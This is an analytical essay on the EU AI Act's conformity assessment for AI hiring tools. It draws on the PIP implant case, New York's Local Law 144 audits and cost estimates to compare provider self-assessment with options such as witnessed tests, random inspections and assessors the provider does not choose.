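Suppose the ranking tool's provider learns a month before launch that recruiters miss most of the tool's errors. A redesign would cost €300,000 in extra work and lost sales. If the provider declares the tool compliant instead, it has a 5% chance of being caught and fined €3 million. The expected fine is €150,000, so a provider that cared only about money would launch the tool without the redesign. These figures are invented, but the same incentive can arise whenever discovery is unlikely.

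Some evidence suggests that companies suppress inconvenient results. New York City requires employers to publish independent audits of certain hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Providers also have reasons to be honest. They sign the declaration of conformity and want to keep their customers. For a company that sells to large, cautious employers, a scandal might cost more than the maximum fine. Providers also know their product better than any outside assessor could.

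But a failure only causes a scandal if somebody notices it. A phone battery that catches fire is hard to miss, but a rejected applicant seldom learns that a recruiter approved a bad score in four seconds. Even at an honest provider, the engineer who designed the score display will probably give it the benefit of the doubt when a test result is ambiguous. So the incentive is real, even if most providers never knowingly sign a false declaration.

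### What documents leave out

In New York, too, an audit of a hiring tool can contain all the required tables without showing how the tool treats people. Auditors there may use "test data" when they have too few real applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 published audits and found at least one that used fake scores from a random-number function.

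Better documents would largely solve this problem. A file that described a realistic trial with working recruiters would be good evidence even if the provider ran the trial itself. But a reader of the file can't see the trials that the provider left out.

Suppose recruiters really catch half of the tool's errors, and the provider has set a pass mark of 70%. In a trial with 20 planted errors, they need to catch 14 to pass, which they would do by luck about 5.8% of the time. If the provider runs ten such trials and files only the best one, the chance of a pass rises to about 45% (1 − 0.942¹⁰). The provider might do this in good faith, adjusting the display slightly after each failure and believing the latest version was good enough.

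Weak documents are therefore a reason to test with real users. They are a reason for an outside check only because the provider's incentive means someone else has to know how many trials it ran. The provider could partly remedy this with little effort by registering each trial and its pass mark with an authority before running it.

### The breast implants that passed eight assessments

An outside assessor can insist on realistic tests and has no launch date to meet. But outside assessors can also miss a great deal, as they did with the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP).

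PIP made silicone breast implants, which needed approval from a notified body under EU law. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. Around 2000, PIP started filling some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical kind. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen describe in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU’s New Approach* how PIP kept purchases of the industrial silicone out of its business records and falsified invoices.

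TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and approved it each time. It announced every visit, never physically inspected the implants, and never audited the business records. The fraud came to light in 2010, after the French supervisory authority received information about possible problems. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. According to *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), a press release on her case from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Court held that a notified body had no general duty under the medical devices directive then in force to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. It did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply.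 The Court also held that notified bodies are involved to protect patients, but national law determines whether patients can claim damages from them.

National courts have disagreed about that. A German appeal court held in 2014 that TÜV Rheinland owed the women no duty of care. A Paris appeal court found the company negligent, according to Euronews' *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021). Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that France's highest ordinary court definitively confirmed the company's liability.

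The size of the damages could make assessors more careful. Another French court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, as The Star's *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported. At that average, 10,000 successful claims would cost about €166 million. However, the awards came more than a decade after the fraud ended.

The comparison with human oversight is imperfect because PIP deliberately hid what it was doing. A provider whose recruiters miss most errors may be hiding nothing and may not even know about the problem. This makes the outsider's task easier, since one well-designed test could reveal it.

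The other weakness in the PIP case is much more relevant here. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's system for making implants without checking the implants. A notified body could make a similar mistake with a face-search system if it read the provider's test report but never watched anyone review a match. Annex VII allows the notified body to demand better tests but doesn't require it to observe any. The annex also doesn't require unannounced audits, although EU medical device law now does, at least once every five years. An outside assessor is likely to find more than the provider only if it examines how people use the system.

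### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a closer comparison for the ranking tool. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have needed a yearly independent audit. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they are using the tool.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US federal authorities generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law sets no minimum.

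In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell a breach from a lawful exemption.

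New York's law covers a tool only if it plays the predominant role in a decision. Employers can stay outside the law by giving that role to human managers, as Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* explains. A recruiter's involvement can therefore remove the need for an audit, even though the audit would not have examined how well the recruiter oversees the tool. The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act are meant to avoid this result. A provider can still wrongly exempt its own system under Article 6(3), but it must at least register that decision.

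Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the published audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Missing data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84. Another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, it selected only 42 of 120 women, and the ratio falls to 0.70.

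Under similarly extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants resembled the others. One auditor gave "passes" even where data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The city did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When they tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department.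 Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that in one call, the operator suggested complaining to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding breaches without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and would probably gain from stricter enforcement.

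New York's experience is a good reason to doubt that hiring an outside auditor is enough by itself. It is weaker evidence against notified bodies, because a national authority must check their competence and independence before designating them. The city also places the audit duty on employers, who often can't see the data and inner workings of a tool they rent. Its audits measure the tool's selection rates, so they would not reveal whether recruiters approve every ranking without reading it.

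The comptroller's result gives some support to independent checking, since a second set of reviewers looking at the same audits found far more potential problems. But the first reviewers had no stake in the tools either, and they had largely failed to use their own formal procedures or the city's technical experts. Independence seems to help mainly when the assessor also has a sound method and uses it.

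### Cost and delay

In its impact assessment for the 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that verification would cost the provider €3,000 to €7,500 per system, roughly 2% to 4% of the €170,000 it assumed for an average high-risk system. It estimated that human oversight would cost the deployer another €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These estimates predate the final law and the standards, and a serious test with working recruiters could cost more.

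The benefit could still be large. In the earlier example with 10,000 applicants, raising the share of errors corrected from 30% to 70% rescued 160 people when reviewers saw every rejection. Suppose an outside check costs €20,000 per tool and leads to that improvement in only one tool out of ten. Ten checks would cost €200,000, or €1,250 per applicant rescued if a single large employer used the improved tool. If 20 similar employers used it, the cost would fall to about €63 per applicant.

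Delay is a more serious objection. If 500 hiring tools needed assessment and ten notified bodies could each handle 20 a year, assessing them all would take two and a half years. Meanwhile, employers would keep using older tools, which might be worse. The delay would hurt small providers most, because they often depend on a single product.

The shortage of assessors is real. Before the 2026 amendment, the European Commission identified delays in designating conformity assessment bodies as one problem among several.

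An outside check could also create false confidence. One vendor in New York advertised that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the audit's public version didn't report how many applicants were in each group. An employer that saw a notified body's certificate might likewise decide that its recruiters could safely skim the applications.

These objections make it hard to justify a full outside assessment of every Annex III system from the first day. They are much weaker against a limited check focused on whether people can oversee the system, which a provider's documents are least likely to show.

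### Options between self-assessment and a notified body

Several designs would add some independence at a lower cost. The estimates below are illustrative and assume that an hour of work costs €50 for a recruiter or other employee and €150 for an assessor.

| Design | Premise it answers | Illustrative cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider witnesses the user test | Documents alone are not enough | €6,700 per tool | Conditions at each employer |
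| Audit at the employer | An outsider finds failures the provider misses | €6,000 per employer | Comes only after sale |
| Random inspection | Providers gain from finding themselves compliant | €300 a year per employer, on average | Misses most employers in any one year |
| Published test results | Providers gain from finding themselves compliant | €800 per tool | Results that the provider leaves out |
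| Assessor not chosen by the provider | An outsider finds failures the provider misses | The usual fee plus administration | Assessors' lack of expertise |

**A witnessed test** could use the trial from the earlier calculation, in which recruiters review 1,240 applications containing 62 planted errors. That takes 62 hours of their time, which costs €3,100. If ten recruiters worked in parallel, the assessor could watch the whole trial in a day. With two more days for preparation and a report, the assessor would cost another €3,600.

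The assessor should choose the planted errors, because a provider that knew them in advance could adjust the display to make them stand out. The assessor should also have to report every trial it attends, including those that fail. Since the provider needs evidence from testing anyway, the only additional cost may be the assessor's €3,600.

**An audit at the employer** is the only design here that would reliably reveal that recruiters have 18 seconds for each application. The assessor might spend a week there, reading logs, talking to recruiters and rereading a sample of rejections. At €6,000 a visit, auditing 500 employers would cost €3 million. The expense is too high for routine audits of small companies, but might be reasonable for employers that process tens of thousands of applications a year.

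**Random inspection** costs less because inspectors don't visit most employers. Inspecting one in 20 of those 500 employers each year would cost €150,000. Authorities already have most of the powers they need, so they mainly need staff.

The effect on providers could be strong. Suppose a provider has 20 customers, and each inspection has a one in four chance of exposing a fault in its design. The chance of discovery within a year would be about 22% (1 − 0.9875²⁰). With the €3 million fine from the earlier example, the expected fine would be about €670,000, more than twice the cost of the redesign. The provider would save money by fixing the tool before launch.

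**Published test results** would let employers compare products and researchers look for weak methods. Preparing a summary might take 16 hours of staff time, or €800. Publication has had problems in New York, where employers put their audits in different places on their websites and some replaced old audits with new ones at the same address. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, recommend a central public collection, a standard format and a duty to preserve earlier versions. The EU's database of high-risk systems could serve this purpose for hiring tools.

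Publication also creates a new reason to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues calculate that a New York employer that published nothing would risk at most $547,500 a year in city penalties, while a bad audit could help someone bring a much larger discrimination lawsuit. An EU duty to publish would need a penalty high enough to outweigh the risk of such a lawsuit. Legislators could also give some legal protection to providers that publish a poor result and promptly fix the fault, without limiting the claims of people the tool has already harmed.

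**An assessor that the provider doesn't choose** has less reason to please the provider. Good evidence for this design comes from pollution control. Wright and colleagues cite several studies in which outside auditors reported false data, including a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, by Duflo and colleagues (2013). Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

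For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement may not be due only to how the auditors were chosen. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging whether a recruiter understands a score.

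The 2026 amendment already uses part of this idea, because the Commission will entrust notified bodies with assessing the systems that the AI Office supervises. Developers of general-purpose models still choose their own outside evaluators under the code of practice. Extending the amendment's approach to other systems would require someone to assign assessors and set fair fees. A provider could also get an assessor with little experience of its type of product.

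A sensible approach for the ranking tool would combine a witnessed test before sale with random inspections of employers afterwards. The test would show whether competent recruiters can oversee the tool, and the inspections would show whether employers let them. Neither would require a notified body to review the provider's entire file.

### How the Commission could extend outside checks

The AI Act lets the Commission introduce outside assessment gradually. Article 43(6) allows it to require assessment under Annex VII "or parts thereof" for the other areas of Annex III. The Commission could therefore probably have notified bodies examine only the human oversight of hiring tools and leave the rest to the provider.

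The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers from the legislators. The Parliament or the Council can block such an act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission's current power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

The power depends on two conditions, how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, and these could keep self-assessment in place whether or not it works well. Most of the evidence about internal control will be in providers' files, which authorities see only if they ask. Notified bodies have little reason to train specialists in hiring tools while no provider needs them.

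None of the codes in Annex XIV covers employment, so a certification company can't yet seek a designation specifically for hiring tools. The Commission can add a code by another delegated act, but unless it does, the "initial phase" in recital 125 could continue indefinitely.

The Commission must report on its delegated powers at least nine months before the five-year period ends, so by about the start of November 2028. By then, the oversight duty for the ranking tool will have applied for only 11 months. If national authorities want the report to draw on evidence from tests of real recruiters, they will have to start testing soon after December 2027.
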